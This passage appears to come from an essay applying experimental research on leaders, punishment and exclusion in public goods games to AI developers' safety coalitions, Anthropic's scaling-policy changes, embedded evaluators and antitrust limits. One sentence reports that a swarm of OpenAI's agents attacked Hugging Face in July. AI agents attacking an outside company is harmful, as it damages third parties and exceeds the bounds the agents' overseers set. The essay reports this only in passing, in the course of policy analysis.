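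How well a team did depended largely on how its leader divided the output in the first round. Seven leaders divided it equally among those who had worked, and five of their teams produced the maximum from the second round until at least the thirteenth. Of the other three leaders, two kept too much for themselves and one paid her workers very unequal amounts. Output fell in all three teams in the next round, and two never recovered. The third did well after its leader began to divide the output equally.

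Eight of the ten leaders rewarded work for most of the game, but six of those eight eventually took the whole output for themselves. Van der Heijden and colleagues conclude that only two leaders seem to have cared about fairness for its own sake.

A selfish leader has good reason to act fairly for a long time. She can seize the 960 points only once, because her team will then stop working and leave her with 120 per round. As long as the team trusts her, she earns 240 points in each round she waits, and she can still seize the output at the end. Followers therefore can't learn much about a leader's character from her fair behaviour in the early rounds, because a selfish leader would have reason to behave the same way.

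The results from Bonn and Tilburg suggest that abuse reduces cooperation when followers can refuse to cooperate and keep what they get by refusing. A Tilburg follower who stopped working was sure of 120 points, which the leader couldn't take away. A Bonn follower who stopped contributing saved at most 10 tokens, and the punisher could take away all of them.

### Punishers who earn a bonus for each fine

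In a public goods game, a leader normally profits from a fine only if it raises contributions. In the worked example, she gains 10 tokens from a fine that makes a free rider contribute all 25 tokens, but nothing from fining someone who already contributes 25. If she is paid for each fine, she also profits from fining the full contributor.

*Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025) tested such payments in a simpler game. One player receives $20 and either keeps it all or gives half to a second player. A third player, the punisher, can then take $5 or $10 from the first. Nobody receives the money she takes, but in some conditions the experimenters pay her a bonus for taking it. The first player knows whether the punisher earns a bonus.

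In the first experiment, which had 950 participants, an unpaid punisher made little difference to sharing, but a paid one reduced it. About 58% of participants shared when there was no punisher, 59% when there was an unpaid one and 49% when there was a paid one. Alam and Rai report replicating the basic result in a public goods game.

Undeserved fines don't seem to explain why people share less when punishers are paid. In a second experiment, played over several rounds, paid punishers fined 23% of players who had shared, compared with 8% for unpaid punishers. But they also fined 72% of players who had kept everything, compared with 51%. At these rates, with a fine of $10, sharing costs the first player an average of $5.10 under a paid punisher and $5.70 under an unpaid one, after accounting for fines. People still shared less under a paid punisher, starting in their first round with her,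 before she had fined anyone.

In a third experiment, Alam and Rai programmed the punisher to be perfectly fair, taking $10 from everyone who kept the money and nothing from anyone who shared. The first player ended up with $10 either way, so sharing cost them nothing. Over eight rounds, sharing increased under both paid and unpaid punishers, but the gap between the two did not shrink.

Limiting the punisher's power worked better. When Alam and Rai told participants that the punisher could fine only players who kept everything, payment no longer reduced sharing.

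Alam and Rai argue that players use fines to infer a punisher's motives. If a punisher gains nothing by fining a selfish player, the player can infer that she disapproves of selfishness and will leave fair players alone. If she earns a bonus, she may only want the money, and sharing may be no protection. Payment also seems to change what people think the game is about. In a survey experiment, 72% of those who imagined a paid punisher thought the game's purpose was to maximise earnings rather than reach a fair outcome, compared with 53% of those who imagined an unpaid one. The new rule dealt with both problems, by protecting fair players and making clear what the fines were for, so the experiments can't show which problem matters more.

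People who would benefit from sharing don't foresee any of this. Alam and Rai let 399 participants in the second player's role choose their conditions, and 42.5% chose a paid punisher, 24.5% an unpaid one and 33% none. Those who chose a paid punisher with a $10 fine could expect $4.73, compared with $5.84 without a punisher. A group may therefore support a harsh, well-paid punisher who makes it poorer.

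Evidence from other settings supports this. *Punishment*, a review of what punishment is used for, describes an experiment in Liberia by Beekman and colleagues in which fines from leaders promoted cooperation only if the leaders received a flat fee instead of profiting from the fines. But profit need not do harm if the rules protect the innocent. Van der Heijden and colleagues describe an experiment by Vyrastekova and van Soest (2003) in which a "police officer" could fine only people who took too much from a shared resource. He kept the fines, and overuse fell substantially.

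### Leaders of real groups in Ethiopia

Students who hold power for an hour may behave differently from people who lead a group for years. *Leader Punishment and Cooperation in Groups* (Kosfeld and Rustagi, 2015) studied the leaders of Ethiopian groups that manage a forest together. Group members played a game in which each could contribute to a common benefit or keep the money, and their leader could punish them as a third party.

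Leaders in the same situation punished in very different ways. Some promoted equality by fining the lower contributor when two members gave different amounts, and promoted efficiency by fining low contributions even when both gave the same. Other leaders, whom Kosfeld and Rustagi call antisocial, punished indiscriminately, so a member couldn't avoid a fine by being generous.

Groups whose leaders emphasised equality and efficiency had better forest outcomes, and groups with antisocial leaders had worse ones. This is some of the best evidence that behaviour in such games reflects something about leadership outside them. It doesn't prove that the leaders caused the difference, because a group that cooperates badly may end up with a worse leader or make a reasonable leader harsher.

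The antisocial leaders in Ethiopia also differ from the punishers in Bonn in that they were third parties. They had no contributions to hold back, so they couldn't use fines to make others pay for a fund from which they profited. Taking away the leader's stake in the fund removes that temptation, but evidently doesn't prevent every kind of bad punishment.

### Elected and randomly chosen punishers

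Followers may respond differently to the same fine depending on how the punisher got her position. Baldassarri and Grossman (2011) tested this in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, with more than 1,500 Ugandan farmers. They gave a single monitor, who did not benefit from the group's contributions, the power to punish. Some groups elected their monitor, and others were assigned one at random. Farmers cooperated more under an elected monitor.

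An election could have this effect because voters choose a better punisher, or because people feel more obliged to obey someone they elected. Baldassarri and Grossman stress the second reason, which they call legitimacy, meaning that followers accept the monitor's right to punish them. Legitimacy may also help explain why groups in the experiment by Gross and colleagues sustained cooperation when members could voluntarily hand their punishment power to others.

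Punishment by a leader may work better than punishment by peers when the group elects the leader. *Strike one hundred to educate one*, a paper on sanctions against whole groups, cites a meta-analysis in which peer punishment worked better than punishment by a central authority. It adds that sanctions from an authority elected by the group work better than those from peers.

But an election doesn't make the winner behave well. Hoeft and Mill cite experiments by Castillo and Hamman in which democratically appointed punishers also contributed too little. They also cite evidence that leaders can become more selfish when they feel their position is legitimate. Electing a leader may therefore make followers more willing to obey her without making her less likely to exploit them.

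### When a sanction seems deserved

Followers seem most willing to accept a sanction when they are sure that acting fairly will protect them. Alam and Rai's change of rules gives the clearest evidence, because it removed the harm from payment without changing the punisher or her bonus. The successful leaders in Tilburg offered similar protection by paying equal amounts to everyone who worked and almost nothing to those who didn't. They had no written rule, but their followers could see the pattern after a round or two.

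The punisher's motives matter most when no rule protects followers from abuse, because followers then have to guess whether she will treat them fairly. They have reason to distrust a punisher who earns a bonus for each fine and to trust one who was elected, at least until her conduct shows otherwise.

It is less clear whether a punisher must also follow her own rule. People in Hoeft and Mill's game condemned punishers who gave less than the others, but the followers of such punishers kept contributing. They may have considered the fines unjust and contributed only because refusing would cost them more. To find out whether followers accept the punishment, an experimenter has to let them leave, vote the leader out or contribute where she can't punish them. Harrell's experiment included such a test, a final unsupervised decision in which the followers of stingy leaders gave little.

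## What does exclusion need in order to work, and do AI developers meet those conditions?

Frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models, face a problem similar to the one in the laboratory, but they meet few of the conditions under which exclusion worked there. A developer contributes when it tests its models for longer, pays for safeguards or delays a release. Everyone, including developers that skip this work, then benefits from a lower risk that an AI system causes a catastrophe. But the Jena experimenters gave their leaders several things that an AI company may not have.

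| Condition | In Jena | Among frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| A benefit the group can withhold | The common fund | Not safety itself, so it must be something else |
| Visible contributions | Exact, after every round | Partial, mostly from companies' own reports |
| A cheap sanction | Free for the leader | Depends on what the others withhold |
| No retaliation | Nobody could exclude the leader | Rivals can hit back |
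| No rival group to join | None existed | Rivals can find other partners |
| Repeated rounds | 24 | Many releases, but one could be decisive |
| A leader who contributes | First, in every round | Depends increasingly on what rivals do |

### A benefit the group can withhold

An expelled participant in Jena lost her share of the common fund, up to 15 tokens in a round. The main difference for AI developers is that an expelled developer would lose nothing comparable, because it would still benefit if the others avoided a catastrophe. The fund gave participants a reason to cooperate and also supplied the penalty for not cooperating, but developers would have to find a penalty elsewhere.

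*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) distinguishes between internal and external penalties. Members of a group impose an internal penalty when they respond to a free rider by contributing less themselves. An external penalty uses a separate relationship, such as trade, as when countries put a duty on goods from a country that won't help protect whales. Internal penalties also hurt the members who impose them. Among AI developers they would be reckless, because each company would respond to a rival's carelessness by becoming careless itself. The penalty therefore has to be external, and it has to take away an excludable benefit, meaning one that can be withheld from a chosen party.

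The deterrence condition from the laboratory then becomes

$$p\,V \ \ge\ G$$

where $G$ is what a developer gains by cutting its safety effort, $V$ is the value of the benefit it loses if the others exclude it, and $p$ is the chance that they do. In Jena, the payoffs of a single game determined both $V$ and $G$. For developers nothing connects the two, so $G$ can grow very large while $V$ stays small.

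The numbers in this example are invented. A developer cuts its safety testing, which lets it release a model three months early and earn an extra \$300 million. It belongs to a group of developers whose benefits are worth \$400 million a year to each member. The other members have a 50% chance of noticing the cut and, if they notice, an 80% chance of expelling the developer, so $p$ is 0.4.

| Situation | Value withheld | Expected loss | Gain from cutting safety |
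|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion for one year | \$400m | \$160m | \$300m |
| Exclusion for two years | \$800m | \$320m | \$300m |
| Two years, but a rival group replaces half the benefit | \$400m | \$160m | \$300m |
| Two years, but the early release earns twice as much | \$800m | \$320m | \$600m |

Exclusion deters the developer only in the second case, and then only just.

Withholding safety research would be a poor way to exclude a developer, because that developer's models would become more dangerous without it and everyone would share the danger.

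### How a climate club attaches a penalty

Nordhaus offers the best-developed design for a penalty of this kind. Climate policy has the same difficulty, because a country that does nothing about its emissions still benefits when other countries cut theirs. In his proposed club, each member keeps its carbon price at or above an agreed target, for example \$25 per ton of carbon dioxide. The excludable benefit is access to members' markets, which they restrict by charging a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the club.

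Nordhaus tested the idea in an economic model that divides the world into 15 regions. In one example, the target is \$25, the other high-income countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. The figures are net benefits in billions of dollars per year.

| | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

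Most of the change comes from the \$36.7 billion that the United States gains as a member by taxing imports from countries still outside. The penalty for staying out is only \$15.6 billion. With the penalty alone, joining would still pay, but by \$7.4 billion instead of \$44.1 billion, and the United States would need to believe there was at least a 53% chance that the others would impose the tariff. With the gain as well, a 16% chance would be enough. This difference matters for AI developers because they may not earn anything by shutting out a rival.

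Nordhaus ran 44 versions of the club, combining four target prices with tariffs from 0% to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined at any target price. With targets of \$12.50 or \$25, tariffs of 2% or 3% were enough to bring in all or nearly all regions. A \$50 target needed a tariff of about 5%. With a \$100 target, some regions stayed out even at 10%. At medium tariffs, the \$100 target produced a lower average carbon price than the \$50 target, because most regions preferred to pay the tariff.

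The higher target fails because it is much more expensive to meet, while the tariff hurts an outsider no more than before. Moving from \$25 to \$100 means cutting emissions by 72% instead of 18%. If costs rise with the square of the cut, as Nordhaus assumes in his basic model, this is about 16 times as expensive. A coalition of AI developers would have the same problem, because the more safety effort it demands, the more valuable the benefit it withholds must be. If risk falls gradually with effort, a modest requirement that nearly every developer accepts could reduce it more than a strict one that most refuse.

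But AI risk may not fall gradually as developers take more care. In Nordhaus's model, each extra ton of emissions does the same harm, and he warns that a catastrophic threshold would make the club less stable. Many combinations of cuts would then keep the world below the threshold, so countries could keep joining and leaving as each tried to leave the cuts to others. If AI developers have to reach some minimum level of care together, each would also prefer to leave it to the others.

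The weakest assumption behind the club is that nobody retaliates. Nordhaus relies on amendments to trade law that would permit the club's tariffs and forbid retaliatory ones. The club would need such amendments anyway, because a flat tariff on all of a country's exports departs from current trade rules and isn't proportional to the country's emissions. In his model, even regions that stay outside are better off with a modest club than with none, which might help win their consent. But the model assumes that governments pursue their national economic interest, and it leaves out domestic politics. It also covers only one period, so it can't show whether the club would survive as the target price rises.

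Nordhaus stresses the danger to the open trading system and presents his results as an extended example rather than a treaty proposal. A government could forbid retaliation among the AI companies in its jurisdiction, but the companies have no such authority over each other.

### Visible contributions

Leaders in Jena saw exactly what each follower gave. When Fischer and colleagues made some of the reported amounts wrong, contributions fell regardless of who had the power to punish.

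Even a developer can struggle to tell how much safety work its models need. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, writes in an account of its safety policy that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that they pose little risk. The tests don't establish that the risk is high, either. Longer laboratory studies might settle the matter, but more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish. A rival sees less of the evidence, so it will find it even harder to judge whether the company has done enough.

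Public reporting helps somewhat, though rivals can still see what a developer has promised more easily than what it has done. Anthropic now promises to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules on publishing plans for managing catastrophic risks. But Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the company sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic's policy requires an independent review only in narrow circumstances.

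In the illustrative example, if better information raised the chance of noticing a cut in safety testing from 50% to 95%, exclusion for one year would then be just enough to deter it.

### A cheap sanction

Leaders in the Jena experiment paid no direct cost to exclude someone, but a developer that refuses to supply a rival loses the revenue. Any sanction can also leave the whole group poorer.

*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on when sanctions are worth their cost. The researchers varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, the number of rounds, the price of a fine and whether members could chat. They had 7,100 people play 360 versions online. Each version in which members could fine each other was paired with one that was identical except that it had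 no fines.

The first wave covered many versions, with one group in each. The second tested 20 new pairs, with 8 to 12 repetitions each. Fines raised contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment in the first wave and from 74% to 82% in the second. But on average they lowered earnings, from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means full cooperation. The fall in the second wave was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

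The effect of fines on earnings varied widely around the averages. In the first wave, it ranged from a 44% loss to a 43% gain after Alsobay and colleagues grouped similar versions. In the second wave, it ranged from a 44% loss to a 29% gain. These extremes probably overstate the true range, since chance accounts for nearly two thirds of the variation between experiments in the second wave, but the rest seems to reflect real differences.

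Whether members could communicate predicted how well fines would work far better than any other feature. When Alsobay and colleagues scrambled this feature in their statistical model, its prediction error rose by 60%, compared with 18% for the next most important feature. They suggest that communication lets members agree on what each should contribute and who should punish, which prevents excessive or vengeful fines. The cost of a fine to the punisher and the amount it took from the target hardly improved the predictions.

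This is encouraging for AI developers, who can talk to each other. But the experiment tested fines between peers rather than exclusion. A cost of one to four coins may also not matter much, while giving up a large customer probably would.

Alsobay and colleagues also asked 553 people, 53 of them academics, to predict the results of the second wave. None did better than the statistical model, and the academics as a group did no better than laypeople. This is a reason to be somewhat skeptical when people, even those who know the research well, are confident that a particular sanction will help or harm cooperation among AI companies.

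### Retaliation and rival groups

Nobody in Jena could exclude the leader in return. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, studied what happens when members can fine whoever fined them. Contributors became less willing to punish free riders, and cooperation broke down. The groups earned less than groups that couldn't punish at all. An earlier version of the paper, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (2004), reports that cooperation declined both in groups that stayed together and in groups whose members changed.

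An excluded developer could retaliate by withholding its own products, hiring away staff or lobbying against the companies that excluded it. The threat alone could protect it from exclusion. In the illustrative example, if fear of retaliation reduces the chance that the others act on what they notice from 80% to 50%, the expected loss from a two-year exclusion falls from \$320 million to \$200 million, which is too little to deter the developer. The threat of retaliation probably protects large companies better than small ones, so a coalition might be able to exclude only members whose conduct matters less.

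An excluded developer can also look for other partners, whereas excluded participants in Jena had to wait alone until the round ended. Nordhaus leaves out this possibility by allowing only one club in his calculations. Allowing several competing clubs would have raised the number of possible arrangements from 32,768 to about a trillion, too many to compute. He notes that real trade and military alliances form separate groups.

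Without outside penalties, countries in his simpler model form very small groups. Ten identical countries split into five pairs, and the average carbon price reaches only a fifth of the efficient level. A larger group would set a higher price, which would give each member more reason to leave and let the others pay. AI developers might split into separate coalitions in the same way, perhaps along national lines. A company expelled from one coalition could then join another.

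### Repeated rounds

Developers release one model after another, so a company that cuts corners today will usually still want something from its rivals next year. Alsobay and colleagues found that longer games made fines more effective only when members could communicate, as developers can.

But if a developer thinks the first company to build a much more capable system will keep a lasting lead, it may treat the current race as the last round. The threat of losing a benefit next year would then have little influence on it. In Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment, contributions collapsed in the last round, when expulsion was no longer possible. Developers don't know which round will be the last, so cooperation might not collapse as suddenly, but it could weaken whenever one of them believes it is close to a decisive advance.

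Exclusion also comes after the offence. A laboratory group can recover from one round of free riding, but if a careless release causes a catastrophe, excluding the developer afterwards achieves nothing. The threat of exclusion is useful only against carelessness that others can detect before it does serious harm.

### A leader who contributes

In Jena, the leader got back no more from a token in the fund than anyone else did, so her followers could see that a high contribution was a sacrifice. A leader with more to gain from the fund may find it harder to get others to contribute.

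Reuben and Riedl (2008), in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, compared groups with equal and unequal stakes in Amsterdam. Groups of three played ten rounds, and each member received 20 tokens per round. In some groups, every member got back 0.5 for each token in the fund. In others, one randomly chosen member got back 1.5 instead, so she profited from every token she contributed. Half of the treatments also let members fine one another, spending one token for every three they took away. The table shows each group's total contribution per round, out of 60.

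| Group | Without fines | With fines | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal stakes | 12.6 | 47.2 | 34.6 |
| One member with a high stake | 26.0 | 37.1 | 11.0 |

When nobody could punish, groups with one high-stake member contributed more, because she gave most of her own tokens. Fines raised contributions much less in these groups than in groups with equal stakes. When fines were possible, the other two members gave 9.3 tokens each, compared with 15.7 in the equal groups. After a fine, members who had given nothing increased their contributions about half as much as in the equal groups. The high-stake member also paid little attention to how the others' contributions compared when she decided whom to fine.

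The others had good reason to resist. Based on the reported averages, fines left the high-stake member about 10 tokens per round better off and each of the others about 4 tokens worse off. In groups with equal stakes, every member gained slightly more than one token. Each treatment had only six to eight groups, so the exact gains and losses are uncertain, but the difference in how much the low-stake members gave is statistically significant (p = 0.033).

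AI developers have unequal stakes too. A company whose customers pay for caution would benefit from strict common standards that cost its rivals more. Those rivals could see its safety work as a business strategy, and so resist any penalty it proposes.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is for a developer to keep contributing when its rivals might not. In September 2023 it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that the policy originally required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

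The pledge always had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund say at first covered only extreme emergencies. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

Other companies did follow part of the example. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that now have one. Publishing a policy demands far less of a company than pausing, so this is weak evidence that rivals would follow a more demanding example.

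Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, no longer contains the general pledge to pause, though the company kept its existing safeguards. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

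Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in effect from April 2, has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, in which the company still promises to delay development or release in two situations. Both concern highly capable models, defined roughly as ones that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If just one competitor introduces a better and affordable safeguard, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

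The company's main reason is a collective action problem. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a much more serious version of the leader's curse, since leaders in the experiments could not lose their place in the game. Anthropic also says that it is hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold, that government action is slow, and that a single company may be unable to build some safeguards. Williams and Freund mention that the old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive obligations.

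Critics question whether anyone can now rely on Anthropic's promises. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments". One participant in a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong recalls that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and on balance they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. That seems right as a judgement of the document, but a believable pledge could have given rivals who were willing to reciprocate a stronger reason to do so.

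In the experiments' terms, Anthropic has moved closer to being a conditional cooperator. Under its old policy, it started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did less. Under the new one, it starts from weaker commitments and will strengthen them if it has a clear lead or rivals do more. If every developer adopted the new policy and none had a clear lead, each could wait indefinitely for the others, even if all preferred strict precautions.

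Such a standoff is more likely because a developer needs strong evidence about every competitor. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a developer has four careful rivals and an 80% chance of obtaining convincing evidence about each, independently of the others. It would then have convincing evidence about all four only 41% of the time. If outside inspectors raised the chance for each rival to 95%, the figure would be 81%.

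## Can an AI developer shut a rival out of a safety coalition?

No AI developer can shut a rival out of a safety coalition on its own, and a group of developers could do so today, but with little effect. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, chooses its own members, but a company it expelled would lose little. The European Union's code of practice for AI models and the White House Accord of September 2026 give their signatories no power over one another. If a coalition had something more valuable to withhold, expelling a rival would carry more legal risk under competition law the more it harmed that rival.

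| Arrangement | Who admits a company | Who could expel it | What it would lose | Known expulsions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | The Forum | Presumably the Forum | Shared warnings about threats and weaknesses | None |
| EU code of practice | Any provider may sign | No other signatory | An easier way to show that it obeys EU law | None |
| White House Accord | Six companies signed with the President | No known procedure | Some public credit | None |

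### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. All six still belonged to it in June 2026, according to congressional testimony by its executive director, Meserole (2026). So the Forum apparently expelled nobody in its first three years.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three criteria for joining. A company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of commitment to safety, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work. As part of the safety criterion, it must publicly acknowledge that these models carry risks. These criteria could keep out a careless applicant, but they also keep out a careful company whose models aren't advanced enough. They apply to admission, and it is unclear how badly a member would have to behave to lose its membership.

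A member expelled from the Frontier Model Forum would mainly lose access to information that other members share. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement, signed by all members in March 2025, to share what they learn about weaknesses in their models, attempts to attack or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members have since exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards), according to the Forum's *Progress Update*.

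This is useful, but losing it would hardly deter a company that expects to gain hundreds of millions of dollars by releasing a model early. The sharing is voluntary, so members can already hold back information from a company they distrust. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trains frontier models without belonging to the Forum. And withholding news of jailbreaks, like withholding safety research, would make the expelled company's models more dangerous.

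Some members would also have to act against their own investments. aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and that Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic. Google's parent company also owns part of Anthropic. Leaders in Jena who excluded a follower lost her contribution for one round, but they had no investment in her that could lose value.

### The EU code of practice

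The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. The code of practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show they meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all three. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

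The Commission decides the consequences of refusing to sign the code, and the signatories have no say. Meta still has to obey the Act and show in some other way that it does, and it can expect more requests for information. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the Act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and may take commitments under the code into account when it decides the amount. It can't fine a company merely for refusing to sign, and its power to fine these providers began only in August 2026, so Meta risked little in the first year.

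The signatories don't seem to have added a penalty of their own when Meta refused to sign the code. The Forum's other five members signed the whole code, and Meta was still a member eleven months after it refused.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord with President Trump. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it commits each company to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, engage an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of oversight.

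The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, so a company could choose an easy test and still claim to comply. Accounts of the text mention no penalty and no way to remove a signatory. A company that broke its commitments might lose the administration's goodwill, which could be worth a lot, but the other companies can't withdraw that goodwill themselves.

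Meta and xAI both signed, although neither had accepted the whole EU code. This fits Nordhaus's finding that climate clubs attract more members with a modest target than with a strict one. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. If those standards become specific, the signatories will at least be able to tell when one of them falls short, which they would need to know before they could exclude anyone fairly.

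### A pledge that a rival promised to match

The best recent case of one developer following another involved no threat of exclusion. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He proposed that companies first let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states.

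Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. The evaluators' job is to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. He also asked governments to require the same of other frontier developers.

Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development amid fears* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the commitment "a great idea" and said "we will do the same". Musk also said he agreed with Amodei, but agreeing with an essay is a much weaker response than promising to match the commitment in it.

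The details took longer to settle. Reuters reported in October, in a story CNA carried as *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that reports would reveal trade secrets. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction.

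METR has the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. One of them, the non-profit SecureBio, was reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission.

OpenAI moved more slowly, as far as outsiders can tell. In mid-October it had still only promised a matching step, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. By early December, Zvi Mowshowitz was writing in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that "the labs" were letting evaluators in but not giving them an employee's full access. This suggests that OpenAI had begun too, though the terms aren't clear. Mowshowitz thinks the companies fell short mainly because real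 access exposes intellectual property and is expensive and annoying to provide.

A separate METR study shows that an outsider can learn how fast a company is developing AI, though the company can still withhold details. In November METR reported that Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace, was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) also quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who acknowledged that the company's many redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details could have helped others to go faster.

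OpenAI's promise is evidence that a developer can influence a rival without being able to punish it, but weaker evidence that Anthropic's example was enough by itself. OpenAI had good reasons to want outside evaluators whatever Anthropic did, because a swarm of its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company also gives up little when it first makes a promise. Other developers may respond less to Altman's promise than to how much access OpenAI actually grants, much as followers in Erfurt came to watch what the other followers gave.

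OpenAI has since tried to set an example of its own, so Anthropic isn't always the one that goes first. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November OpenAI published figures on how its models had improved over time at predicting text in training, asked other companies to do the same, and proposed this as a way to measure the pace of development.

Amodei believes recruitment leads rivals to follow Anthropic's example. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a less careful rival loses staff without a coalition having to organise it. But the evidence is his own account, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at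 Anthropic. In the same essay, Amodei also proposes a law that would require embedded evaluators, so he evidently doesn't expect example and recruitment to be enough.

### When expelling a rival is illegal

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the reasons for them. They judge the rest by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a joint decision to slow development could count as an agreement to restrict output, which can be illegal without that weighing.

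Expelling a rival raises a different problem. A group boycott is an agreement among companies to refuse to deal with another company, or to cut it off from suppliers or customers. (A company that decides on its own not to deal with a rival isn't taking part in a boycott, and the law gives it far more freedom.)

Good intentions are unlikely to excuse an agreement that restricts competition. In Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC (1941), dress designers had refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that even if copying were wrong, that would not justify the boycott. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an association had banned competitive bidding because it feared that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Court rejected that argument because it amounted to saying that competition itself was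 bad.

The case most like an expulsion from a safety coalition is Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery (1985). A buying cooperative of office-supply shops had expelled a member without a hearing. The Court declined to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal unless the shop could show that the cooperative had market power or sole access to something a competitor needs. Without that showing, a court would apply the rule of reason.

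By this standard the Forum could probably expel a member lawfully, because a developer can evidently compete without belonging to it. But an exclusion that does so little harm won't deter anyone. If losing membership would hurt a developer enough to deter it, a court is more likely to find that the developer needs membership to compete. The coalition could still defend itself under the rule of reason, but it would have to show some benefit to competition, such as products that customers have more reason to trust. A general appeal to public safety might fail, as it did for the engineers.

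Standards bodies have more freedom to exclude rivals, provided that the companies that stand to gain don't control the result. In Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988), makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court refused to shield the manufacturers from antitrust liability. It accepted that private safety standards can benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure prevents biased members from distorting that judgement.

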